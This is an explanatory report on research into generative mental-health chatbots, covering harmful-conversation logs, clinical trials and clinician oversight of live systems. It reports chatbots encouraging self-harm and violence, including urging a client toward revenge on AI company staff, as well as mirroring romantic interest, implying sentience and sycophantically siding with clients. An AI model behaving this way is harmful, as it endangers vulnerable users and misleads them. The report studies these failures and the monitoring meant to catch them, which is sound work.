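
Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher, had tested chatbots with invented messages. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, he became convinced that simulations were not enough and turned to real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused them psychological harm. Many of these people came from a support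 group, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers drew up 28 codes for what clients and chatbots did, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. A language model applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. When people checked 560 messages, they agreed with the model 77.9% of the time. For the most serious categories, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for thoughts of violence.

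After the clients expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They did worse with thoughts of violence, which they discouraged in 16.7% of cases and encouraged in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which is probably a mix-up with the rate of discouragement. One client wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

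A single log like this disproves the claim that a chatbot never encourages violence. The logs also show how a spiral develops. After a client expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

The same logs can't show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs without evidence of delusions. For the same reason, the roughly 10% rate at which chatbots encouraged self-harm may not apply to conversations about suicide in general. Even among people in delusional spirals, the rate is uncertain because it is based on 69 messages, and a few people may have written most of them.

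It is also hard to tell which behaviours contributed to the harm without logs from heavy users who were not harmed. For example, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but that category included summarising what the user had said to show understanding, which counsellors often do. Such summaries accounted for 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and they may be just as common in conversations that helped people.

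Cause and effect are unclear for engagement too. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and brought up romance more often. Moore and colleagues present this as a correlation. They also had no diagnoses or medical records, so they could not establish how ill the clients were before using the chatbot.

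Conversation length matters for testing. The median conversation had only 14 messages, which a typical simulated test would cover, but a few extremely long ones raised the average to about 82. The shorter half of the conversations can contain at most about 33,000 of the 391,562 messages, so over 90% of the messages were in the longer half.

Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and newer models seem to be safer. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with clients in crisis, using anonymised information about real ChatGPT and Claude use to make them more realistic. In its August 2026 results, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts from harmful chats and also found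 large differences between models. Neither study measured how many people still get into a spiral.

### Alerts that did not reach parents

Part of a product can also fail even when the model's replies are good. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is supposed to notify parents of dangerous conversations. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that the alerts often did not arrive. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert.

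OpenAI disputed the result. A spokesperson said the alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links the accounts, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Most of the tests may therefore have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts early enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered a notification.

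These were test accounts, so nobody knows how many real parents have missed an alert. But even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a teenager can be in danger during those first hours, and a parent who has just linked the accounts will probably assume the alerts already work.

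## Do clients get better?

A system can respond safely to every client in crisis and still leave its clients as depressed as they were. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to measure clients' symptoms before and after they use it and compare the change with that in similar people who don't use it.

### Symptom scales and comparison groups

Most trials use two questionnaires, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) for depression and the seven-item Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) for anxiety. Clients rate how often each symptom has troubled them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 27 for depression and from 0 to 21 for anxiety, and higher scores mean more severe symptoms.

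*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) explains how Talking Therapies, a programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), uses these scores to define outcomes. A client who scores at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7 counts as a clinical case. Recovery means that a client who started as a case no longer is one. Reliable improvement means a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. Reliable recovery requires both recovery and reliable improvement.

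A client can achieve one of these outcomes without another. Suppose two clients have low anxiety scores throughout. One goes from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 and has recovered, though one point could easily be chance. The other goes from 24 to 14 but hasn't recovered. A service that reports only its recovery rate will look better if its clients start with mild symptoms.

To compare trials that use different scales, researchers often report Cohen's d:

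d = (average change in one group − average change in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Some studies have only one group and use d for the change from before to after, which is a different quantity and usually larger.

Clients' improvement during a trial is bigger than any improvement the chatbot causes, because people tend to join when they feel worse than usual and many would feel better a month later anyway. Requiring a minimum symptom score for entry strengthens this effect. Clients may also improve because they expect to, or because somebody is taking an interest in them. Comparing them with people on a waiting list takes natural recovery out of the result, but people on the list know that they aren't getting help yet. Only a comparison with another activity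 can show whether the chatbot itself adds anything.

### Therabot against a waiting list

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial of a generative system in 2025. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, they used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had access to the chatbot Therabot and received a daily prompt to use it, while the other 104 waited for it. The Therabot group then kept the app for another four weeks without prompts.

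*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a National Elf Service review by a researcher not involved in the trial, gives the depression scores.

| Average fall in PHQ-9 score since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Anxiety also fell more with Therabot, with an effect size (d) of 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For concerns about weight, the figures were 0.82 and 0.63. Seven people dropped out, which is very few for an app.

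*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review, gives an effect size (d) of 0.845 for depression at four weeks. Dividing the difference of 3.50 points by the standard deviation of the change, about 6.1, gives only 0.58. The higher figure presumably comes from the trial's statistical model. Both figures describe a worthwhile benefit, but differences between chatbots' effect sizes in different papers may partly reflect how those effect sizes were calculated.

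Therabot's benefit over the waiting list lasted after the daily prompts stopped at week 4, but it hardly grew. Between weeks 4 and 8, Therabot users improved by another 1.80 points and people on the waiting list by 1.59. It is hard to say whether the prompts mattered, because a treatment may produce most of its benefit in the first month anyway. To find out, Heinz and colleagues would have needed a third group that used Therabot without prompts from the start.

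The main weakness is that Therabot was compared with a waiting list. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people waiting for a treatment may be disappointed or put off other ways of getting better until their turn comes. The National Elf Service review adds that about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment, but this matters less because random assignment should spread those people fairly evenly. The larger problem is that comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Therabot's clinical training had any effect. Four weeks of daily conversation with any reasonably kind chatbot might have helped as much.

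### Against ChatGPT, a workbook and human therapists

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a purpose-built system, with ordinary ChatGPT. ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy, a brief treatment that helps the client find a small next step. The researchers randomly assigned 185 adults to three weeks of ChatMind, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The analysis covers the 147 who completed the first questionnaire properly.

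Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell more among people who used ChatMind or ChatGPT than among people who only filled out questionnaires. The effect was 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT, and the two chatbot groups did not differ significantly on any measure. The ChatGPT group talked to the normal app about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot.

The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the standard error of d is roughly √(1/44 + 1/60) ≈ 0.20, so a true difference of 0.4 in either direction could produce a result near zero. A difference of 0.4 is almost as large as the benefit of either chatbot over questionnaires.

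The benefit is also uncertain. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. ChatGPT's effect on the PHQ-9 had a p-value of 0.02, uncorrected for testing four outcomes. Multiplying it by four to correct for this gives 0.08, which is not significant. Dropout was substantially higher in the ChatMind group, where 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT, though ChatMind's software counted the sessions while ChatGPT users reported their own.

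*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of Limbic Care, an app from the British company Limbic that delivers CBT exercises through conversation. For six weeks, 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores received either the app or a digital workbook, which contained the same CBT course as plain text, pictures and boxes to fill in.

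| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Average fall in GAD-7 | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People spent nearly four times as long with the app and got no more benefit from it. The trial was large enough to make this result informative, since the 95% intervals for the weekly rates of change, multiplied by six weeks, allow a difference of less than one point on either scale. About 83% of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

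It is less clear whether the app and the workbook both worked or neither did, because there was no untreated group. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both worked, since scores fell by more than is typical on a waiting list and fell faster among people who used their materials for longer. But people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.63 points on the PHQ-9 in four weeks, almost exactly as much as both Limbic groups did in six. The people on the waiting list may have had more severe symptoms and so more room to improve. People who are starting to feel better may also find it easier to open an app or a workbook, which could explain why longer use went with faster improvement.

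In the 2023 Woebot trial, Campellone and colleagues measured how clients experienced a generative and a scripted version of the program. They did not measure symptoms as an outcome, so the trial can't settle whether generated replies help more than scripted ones. Clients said the generative version correctly summed up the problem they described 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Yet satisfaction was almost the same, at 23.5 and 24.0 out of 32, and so was the clients' sense of a bond with the program.

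Clients in that trial apparently couldn't tell which version they had. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If everyone who was wrong chose the other version, about two thirds of each group believed they were talking to the generative one. So this is one of the few trials where expectations probably didn't favour either group.

Instructions may matter more than the choice of model. In *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with supportive instructions, GPT-4 without them, and a waiting list in a pilot with 60 Afghan women. They attribute the therapeutic effect to the instructions rather than to the model alone. But the groups averaged only 20 women, so the finding needs testing in a bigger trial, and Kuta and colleagues' ChatGPT group did fairly well without special instructions.

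Trials comparing chatbots with human therapists have had mixed results. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform ended with less anxiety than those in face-to-face group therapy. In a trial that Cavalera and colleagues review, 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones received either daily support from a chatbot called Friend or three hours of psychotherapy a week. Both groups improved, but the therapy group improved more. Most services offer far less than three hours a week with a psychologist, so a chatbot could be much less effective than that therapy and still compare well with the care a client would actually get.

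Some results are negative. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (November 2026) reported that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. The chatbot may not help, or too few women may have kept using it. Either explanation would be a similar reason for a health service not to pay for access.

### Pooled results

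Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, find a modest benefit for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) found an effect size of 0.40 for depression across ten studies with 1,301 people. For anxiety, the effect size across eight studies was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026) pooled 15 randomised trials and found a small to moderate effect on depression, but no effect on anxiety that remained after correcting for unpublished results.

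If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, an effect size of 0.40 is an average difference of 2 points. Few clients would notice a 2-point change in themselves. But the same average can also come from a minority who improve a lot and a majority who don't.

The results again depend heavily on the comparison group. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), which covers university students, chatbots beat inactive or low-intensity comparisons by 0.41 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety. They showed no reliable benefit for depression against another conversational program, but only two comparisons tested this, and their combined interval runs from a moderate benefit to a large disadvantage.

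These averages are weak evidence about current systems, because they mix scripted chatbots with generative ones. Kuta and colleagues note that even a 2025 meta-analysis of trials in young people included only three generative systems. *Barriers and Facilitators* mentions a larger generative trial by Zhao and colleagues with 865 people, whose symptoms had fallen significantly after four weeks.

### Improvement in services

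Studies of people using a product in ordinary life are less artificial than trials, but most have no random assignment. In their pilot of Ash, Hull and colleagues followed 299 American adults for up to 12 months, all of whom had at least moderate depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, and the improvement was still there after a year.

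These are before-and-after figures, so they can't be compared directly with Therabot's. If the depression figure uses the spread of scores at the start, it corresponds to an improvement of about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9. Hull and colleagues point out that their participants improved more than comparison groups in psychotherapy research usually do. That is a fair argument, but Therabot's waiting list, recruited through the same kind of advertisement, improved nearly as much, by 4.22 points in eight weeks.

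People also had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire to be included in the analysis, so someone who tried Ash for three days, felt worse and deleted it would not appear. About 2% of the 217 people who answered after six weeks had got worse on each scale.

Hull and colleagues also grouped participants by how their symptoms, activity and social contact changed together. They classed 57.2% as non-responders, 37.1% as improving and 5.7% as improving rapidly, so the average improvement came largely from a minority. Participants who felt a stronger working relationship with Ash in week 2 improved more by week 6, but the strength of that relationship explained only about a tenth of the variation in their scores.

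Use of Ash fell steeply. Almost everyone held a session in the first two weeks, 54% did in weeks 7 to 10, and 35% did at any time in the second half of the year. The typical participant sent no messages in those last six months. If Ash caused the improvement, the effect lasted after most people had stopped using it. The same pattern would appear if people recovered on their own and no longer needed the app.

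NHS patients in group therapy have used Limbic's app to do CBT exercises between sessions. Habicht and colleagues studied 244 patients in therapist-led groups across five services. Of these, 150 chose to do their exercises with the app and 94 used ordinary worksheets. The app users attended more sessions, dropped out less often, and had higher rates of reliable improvement, recovery and reliable recovery.

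The two groups had the same therapy and similar exercises, but patients chose which group they were in. A patient who installs an extra app in the first session may be more determined to get better. Habicht and colleagues checked for differences in age, gender, starting symptoms and waiting time, among other things, but none of these measures determination.

McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest how much it could matter whether patients choose an app or are assigned it. To plan their randomised trial, they used records of 240 NHS patients, 147 of whom had chosen to use Limbic Care. The app users' anxiety had improved by 0.8 points more than the others'. In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to the app or a workbook, the workbook group improved by 0.67 points more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

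Limbic could reasonably reply that the NHS patients also had a therapist, who assigned the exercises and could discuss them the following week, whereas the trial participants did not. Perhaps the app helps people make use of therapy but does little alone. A trial could test this with little disruption to the service by randomly assigning whole therapy groups to the app or the worksheets.

### Rated skill and recovery

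Researchers can also ask experts how well a system conducts therapy. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) had 227 people take part in live, unscripted sessions. Each person talked to a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same kind of model with Limbic's clinical reasoning layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The layer is software that analyses the conversation and steers the model towards suitable CBT techniques.

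Twenty-two clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT, without knowing who had conducted each session. Models with the layer scored 43% higher than models without it, and they outscored the human therapists. The layer helped all four models about equally.

This is strong evidence that the layer makes a model's sessions look more like good CBT. But the clients rated the AI and human sessions about the same. Transcripts also leave out a therapist's tone of voice and timing, and a scale that rewards visible technique may favour a system built to apply it in every session. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes another evaluation, which found that chatbots showed a lot of empathy but had trouble adapting CBT techniques to the individual.

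To learn whether people recovered, which a single session can't show, Rollwage and colleagues analyzed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app, some in North America and some during NHS therapy. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the reasoning layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

Exposure was not randomized. The layer does little during open conversation and most during structured sessions, so clients who choose more structured work get more exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that the layer has no effect, and that 60% of committed clients recover compared with 25% of the others. If committed clients made up 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the low-exposure group, the recovery rates would still be 52% and 33%. Real clients probably don't divide that sharply between the groups, so the layer may well account for part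 of the gap.

The randomised trials give some reason to doubt that better conversations lead to better outcomes. Woebot's generative version understood clients' problems far more often, but clients were no more satisfied. People found Limbic Care more personal than the workbook and used it much more, but their symptoms improved no faster. Raising a model's skill ratings improves something clinicians value, but developers still need a trial to show that clients benefit.

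### A trial as a third arrangement

A trial is closer to live use than any laboratory test. The clients have real symptoms and react to what the system writes, and the system builds on its own earlier replies inside a working product. But the researchers choose who takes part, encourage participants to continue and usually monitor the trial in some way. These conditions are part of the configuration being tested, just as the system prompt is.

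| Study | Clients | What encouraged use | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot trial | Adults who passed a symptom screening | Daily prompts for four weeks | Staff checked replies after clients had received them |
| Kuta and colleagues | Adults in no psychiatric treatment | Two emails a week and a set number of sessions | Crisis detection in ChatMind, ChatGPT's own safeguards |
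| McFadyen and colleagues | Adults in no therapy who reported no risk of harming themselves or others | Paid weekly surveys, advice to use the materials four times a week | Software checked messages and replies, researchers read weekly health reports |
| Hull and colleagues | Adults without psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts | Regular questionnaires in the app | Safety classifiers, clinicians reviewed flagged sessions |
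| Habicht and colleagues | Patients in NHS group therapy | Exercises from a therapist, notifications | A therapist led the treatment, software monitored every conversation |

When a product leaves a trial, how much people use it will probably change first. Therabot's users spent an average of 6.18 hours with it in a trial with daily prompts. Limbic Care's users, who got no reminders apart from the surveys, spent about one hour with it over six weeks, and only five minutes in the last week. The two apps and their users differed in other ways, but a service that released Therabot without prompts can't assume its clients would use it for six hours. More use doesn't guarantee more benefit, as the Limbic trial showed, but a client who stops after one conversation is unlikely to benefit much.

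The clients also differ between trials and live use. Anyone can download an app, including people a trial turns away because they are suicidal, psychotic or already in treatment. A trial that excludes these people provides no evidence about whether the system helps or harms them. But people who look for an app themselves may be more motivated than people who join a study through an online panel, so the average benefit could be higher in live use.

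Removing the staff would probably have little effect on average symptom scores. In the Therabot trial, staff corrected 13 inappropriate replies, and clients sent about 26,000 messages. Without those corrections, the average PHQ-9 score would have been almost the same. The corrections may have mattered a great deal to the people who received those replies, but a symptom average isn't designed to detect that.

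Trials are also too small to find rare harms. None of the 322 people in McFadyen and colleagues' app group had a serious adverse event, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9% over six weeks. In a service with 100,000 similar clients, 0.9% would be 900 people.

The model may have changed by the time clients use it. Campellone and colleagues named the exact models behind Woebot's replies, as more studies should. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies in which 99.3% tested a closed model without giving enough information to identify its version. The system can also change during a study. Kuta and colleagues' ChatGPT users started on GPT-4o and moved to a smaller model when they reached their message limit, and the Ash data span 16 months, during which Slingshot AI may have updated the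 product several times.

A company can keep running experiments after it releases a product. It could assign new clients at random to daily, weekly or no reminders and compare their symptoms after two months. When it replaces the model, it could move half of its clients to the new one a few weeks before the rest. Neither experiment would withhold support from anyone, and both would test the product with the people who use it.

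## What do clinicians do while a system is running?

Few systems have clinicians following live conversations. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 purpose-built systems, and most of the studies reported no human monitoring during use. Where clinicians are involved, their role ranges from approving every reply to advising during development.

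| What clinicians do | Example | When they see a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each reply | Drafting assistant on an Indian crisis hotline | Before the client does |
| Read everything soon afterwards | Therabot | After the client does |
| Respond to alerts | Grow Therapy's AI coach | After software detects a risk |
| Audit samples later | Ash | Later, and only a small share |
| Advise during development | ChatGPT | During testing |

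A service can combine several of these. Grow Therapy, for example, also audits samples and has psychologists write the coach's instructions.

### Approving each reply

On a WhatsApp crisis hotline in India, a language model drafts messages for the counsellors. A counsellor can ask for a draft at any point, then send, edit or discard it. The assistant has supported more than a million messages. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors who used it in 2025. The counsellors substantially edited the draft in 29.5% of cases. The other 70.5% includes drafts they rejected as well as drafts they sent almost unchanged, so it is not an acceptance rate.

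Counsellors deleted a question in 55% of the messages they edited and cut expressions of empathy in a third. One counsellor complained that the assistant moved on to coping techniques "way too soon". A safety classifier would probably let all these drafts through, because nothing in them is dangerous. Only someone following the conversation would notice that a client needs more room to talk, or that the exhausted client who sings in a choir isn't afraid of the other singers.

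Approval protects clients only if the counsellor reads the draft properly. Pham and colleagues interviewed 20 counsellors, 85% of whom turned to the assistant when they were overloaded and had the least attention to spare for checking it. More than half worried about losing their own skills. The researchers suspect that offering complete drafts leads counsellors to prioritise speed over real engagement with the client, and suggest offering single phrases or safety warnings instead. They did not measure client outcomes, so it is unclear how much safer approval made the conversations.

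### Therabot: reading everything afterwards

In the Therabot trial, participants received the chatbot's replies immediately. According to the National Elf Service review, trained staff supervised all the replies after they were sent. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes these staff as clinicians and researchers. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, monitored all the messages himself, with the participants' consent.

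According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health summary, staff stepped in 15 times for safety concerns, such as a client expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice. To correct a reply, the team contacted the client directly.

Clients sent about 26,000 messages, so if each message got one reply, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. Only about 100 people used Therabot, so if each correction went to a different person, about one client in eight received one. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Staff in a service open to everyone would therefore probably have to step in more often.

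Therabot also had a crisis procedure that did not depend on staff noticing a message. When a classifier detected a possible crisis, a flashing button offered the client a direct connection to 911, the 988 crisis line or a text service, and a member of the care team called or texted the client. Therabot kept talking even if the client ignored the button and didn't answer the phone. Jacobson told Hepburn that cutting off the conversation could do serious harm. He also acknowledged false alarms, such as when clients talked about death with no intention of acting on it.

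When clinicians read replies only after they are sent, a client may act on a bad one before anyone catches it. MedPath reports that use was highest late at night and in moments of acute distress, and few teams have staff reading replies at 2 a.m. Some services set a time limit for review. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the company Alan has a physician rate each reply from its general health chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes.

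### An AI coach between therapy sessions

Grow Therapy is a US company that connects clients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians. Its AI coach helps clients reflect and practise skills between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes how the company oversaw about 350,000 conversations with the coach over ten months. Under its instructions, the coach must not diagnose, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis, and must refer clients to their therapist instead.

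While the coach writes its reply, another language model checks the client's message for signs of risk. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of help. If the client seems to be actively suicidal or in danger, the software pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line number and notifies the therapist.

Therapists have a control panel that shows their clients' coaching conversations and any safety alerts. They can turn the coach off for one client or all of them. After a pause, they decide whether the client gets it back.

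A therapist can interpret an alert better than a stranger could, because the therapist knows whether a client says "I can't do this any more" about work every week or has never said it before. But a therapist who is asleep or in another appointment may not see the alert right away. Clients are also much less protected if their therapist can read their conversations but doesn't. Scult and colleagues don't report how many alerts therapists received, how soon they opened them, or how often they read conversations that had triggered no alert.

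Grow Therapy pauses the conversation in a crisis, while Therabot continued it. Pausing prevents the coach from making things worse, but it leaves the client with a phone number and possibly nobody to talk to. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) points out that there is little evidence that showing people a crisis line number works. In the only study of uptake it mentions, about a third of users said they would follow through. If few clients call the number, the therapist's response to the alert matters a great deal.

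Some services with a therapist work differently. In the NHS groups that Habicht and colleagues studied, Limbic's own software and research team monitored the conversations.

### How many people does it take to review the alerts?

Suppose that a service has N = 100,000 conversations a day and that a share p = 1% of them involve a risk, which is the rate clinicians found in their random sample of Ash conversations. The software detects every real case, so its sensitivity s is 100%. It correctly ignores 99% of the other conversations, which is its specificity c. The number of alerts is then

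N × [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)] = 100,000 × [0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01] = 1,000 + 990 = 1,990

About half of the alerts are false. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each takes about 166 hours a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift on alerts, the service needs 28 reviewers every day. Reading all 100,000 conversations at the same speed would take more than 8,300 hours and nearly 1,400 reviewers.

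Small changes in these assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumptions | Real alerts | False alerts | Share false | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 990 | 50% | 166 |
| Specificity of 95% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 83% | 496 |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% | 92 |
| Risk in 0.1% of conversations | 100 | 999 | 91% | 92 |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 900 | 990 | 52% | 158 |

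Lowering the sensitivity to 90% would save about eight hours of work a day, but the service would miss 100 people at risk.

These hours cover only the reading. If one in ten real cases needed a half-hour phone call, the calls would add 50 hours. The number of calls depends heavily on who the clients are. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and none met the threshold for a call, but the pilot had excluded people with suicidal thoughts.

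Alerts also don't arrive evenly. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 1,990 alerts would keep about seven reviewers busy at any time. If half of them came within a six-hour period at night, the service would need about 14 reviewers during those hours.

A false alarm rate of 50% does little harm to reviewers' attention, because half the alerts are real. Someone reading all of Therabot's replies would find about one in 2,000 that needed correcting, or one every five and a half hours at ten seconds a reply. Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing everything may even make a service less safe, and cite research in which motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Reviewers may do better, because conversations are more absorbing than the monotonous tasks typical of such research, but probably not well enough to be relied on for a whole shift.

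### What later reviews can find

Some faults don't trigger an alert because no single message reveals them. At Grow Therapy, a language model scores every conversation, and clinicians then read a selection. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of the rest.

The clinicians found that the safety software was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis lines, and the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people because it picked up the client's view over many turns. The company then reduced how much earlier conversation the model received. Scult and colleagues report that the coach became measurably less sycophantic, though they give no figures. This is evidence from a live product that a long conversation history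 can make a model too agreeable.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the software had flagged as in unflagged ones. That makes the scores useful for choosing what to read, but the unflagged conversations could still contain most of the problems, so the random sample is essential. For example, if the software flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the others are poor, then 20 poor conversations are flagged and 45 are not.

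For ChatGPT, OpenAI mainly uses clinicians as advisers. More than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in its network contributed to its October 2025 work on mental health. They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of replies from different models and gave general advice. This can improve the replies that millions of people receive, but nobody in this role notices when a particular client is getting worse. Using clinicians this way also makes the quality of their ratings very important.

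### How far clinicians agree

The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time, but part of that agreement is due to chance. If two clinicians each approved a random half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time. Agreement of 74% would then give a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each approved 80% of the replies, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19.

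Agreement can be much lower. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models on eight aspects of safety and quality. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually considered the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer most needs a clear answer. Clinicians also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues note that when psychiatrists tested the current US diagnostic manual, kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

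Practising clinicians agreed far more when using the VERA-MH rubric for suicide risk, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 (*VERA-MH*, 2026). They read whole simulated conversations instead of single replies and answered a limited set of questions in a fixed order. A strict rubric can produce agreement by settling in advance what clinicians would otherwise dispute, but it can't do this for issues it doesn't cover, such as refused referrals.

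Very high agreement can also be misleading. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that three clinicians all agreed on 96% of ratings when these were simplified to adequate or inadequate. If each clinician rated a random 98% of replies as adequate, all three would agree 94% of the time by chance. The reported 100% "majority agreement" was guaranteed, because three people choosing between two options always produce a majority.

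How much this disagreement weakens clinicians' ratings as a standard depends on its cause. Suppose every reply has a right rating and clinicians make independent mistakes. If each clinician is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For 74% agreement, a is about 0.85, and a majority of three clinicians would be right about 94% of the time. In that case, a developer could get a good standard by having more clinicians rate each reply.

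Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, found that their psychiatrists differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed these differences to their approaches to treatment. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the client engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Adding raters would not resolve this, because the majority would depend on how many people of each view the developer recruited. Averaging would not help either, since a 1 and a 5 would become a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but the same disagreement exists between products. The developers of Therabot and Grow Therapy's coach made opposite choices about whether to continue a conversation in a crisis.

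A developer should therefore decide what the system is supposed to do in such cases, say so publicly, and ask clinicians whether each reply does it. The developer should publish the individual ratings along with the average. In live services, too, whether an alert leads to a phone call may depend on who is on shift. Having two people review every alert would reveal such differences, but in the example above it would increase review time from 166 to 332 hours a day.

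### Safety against access and privacy

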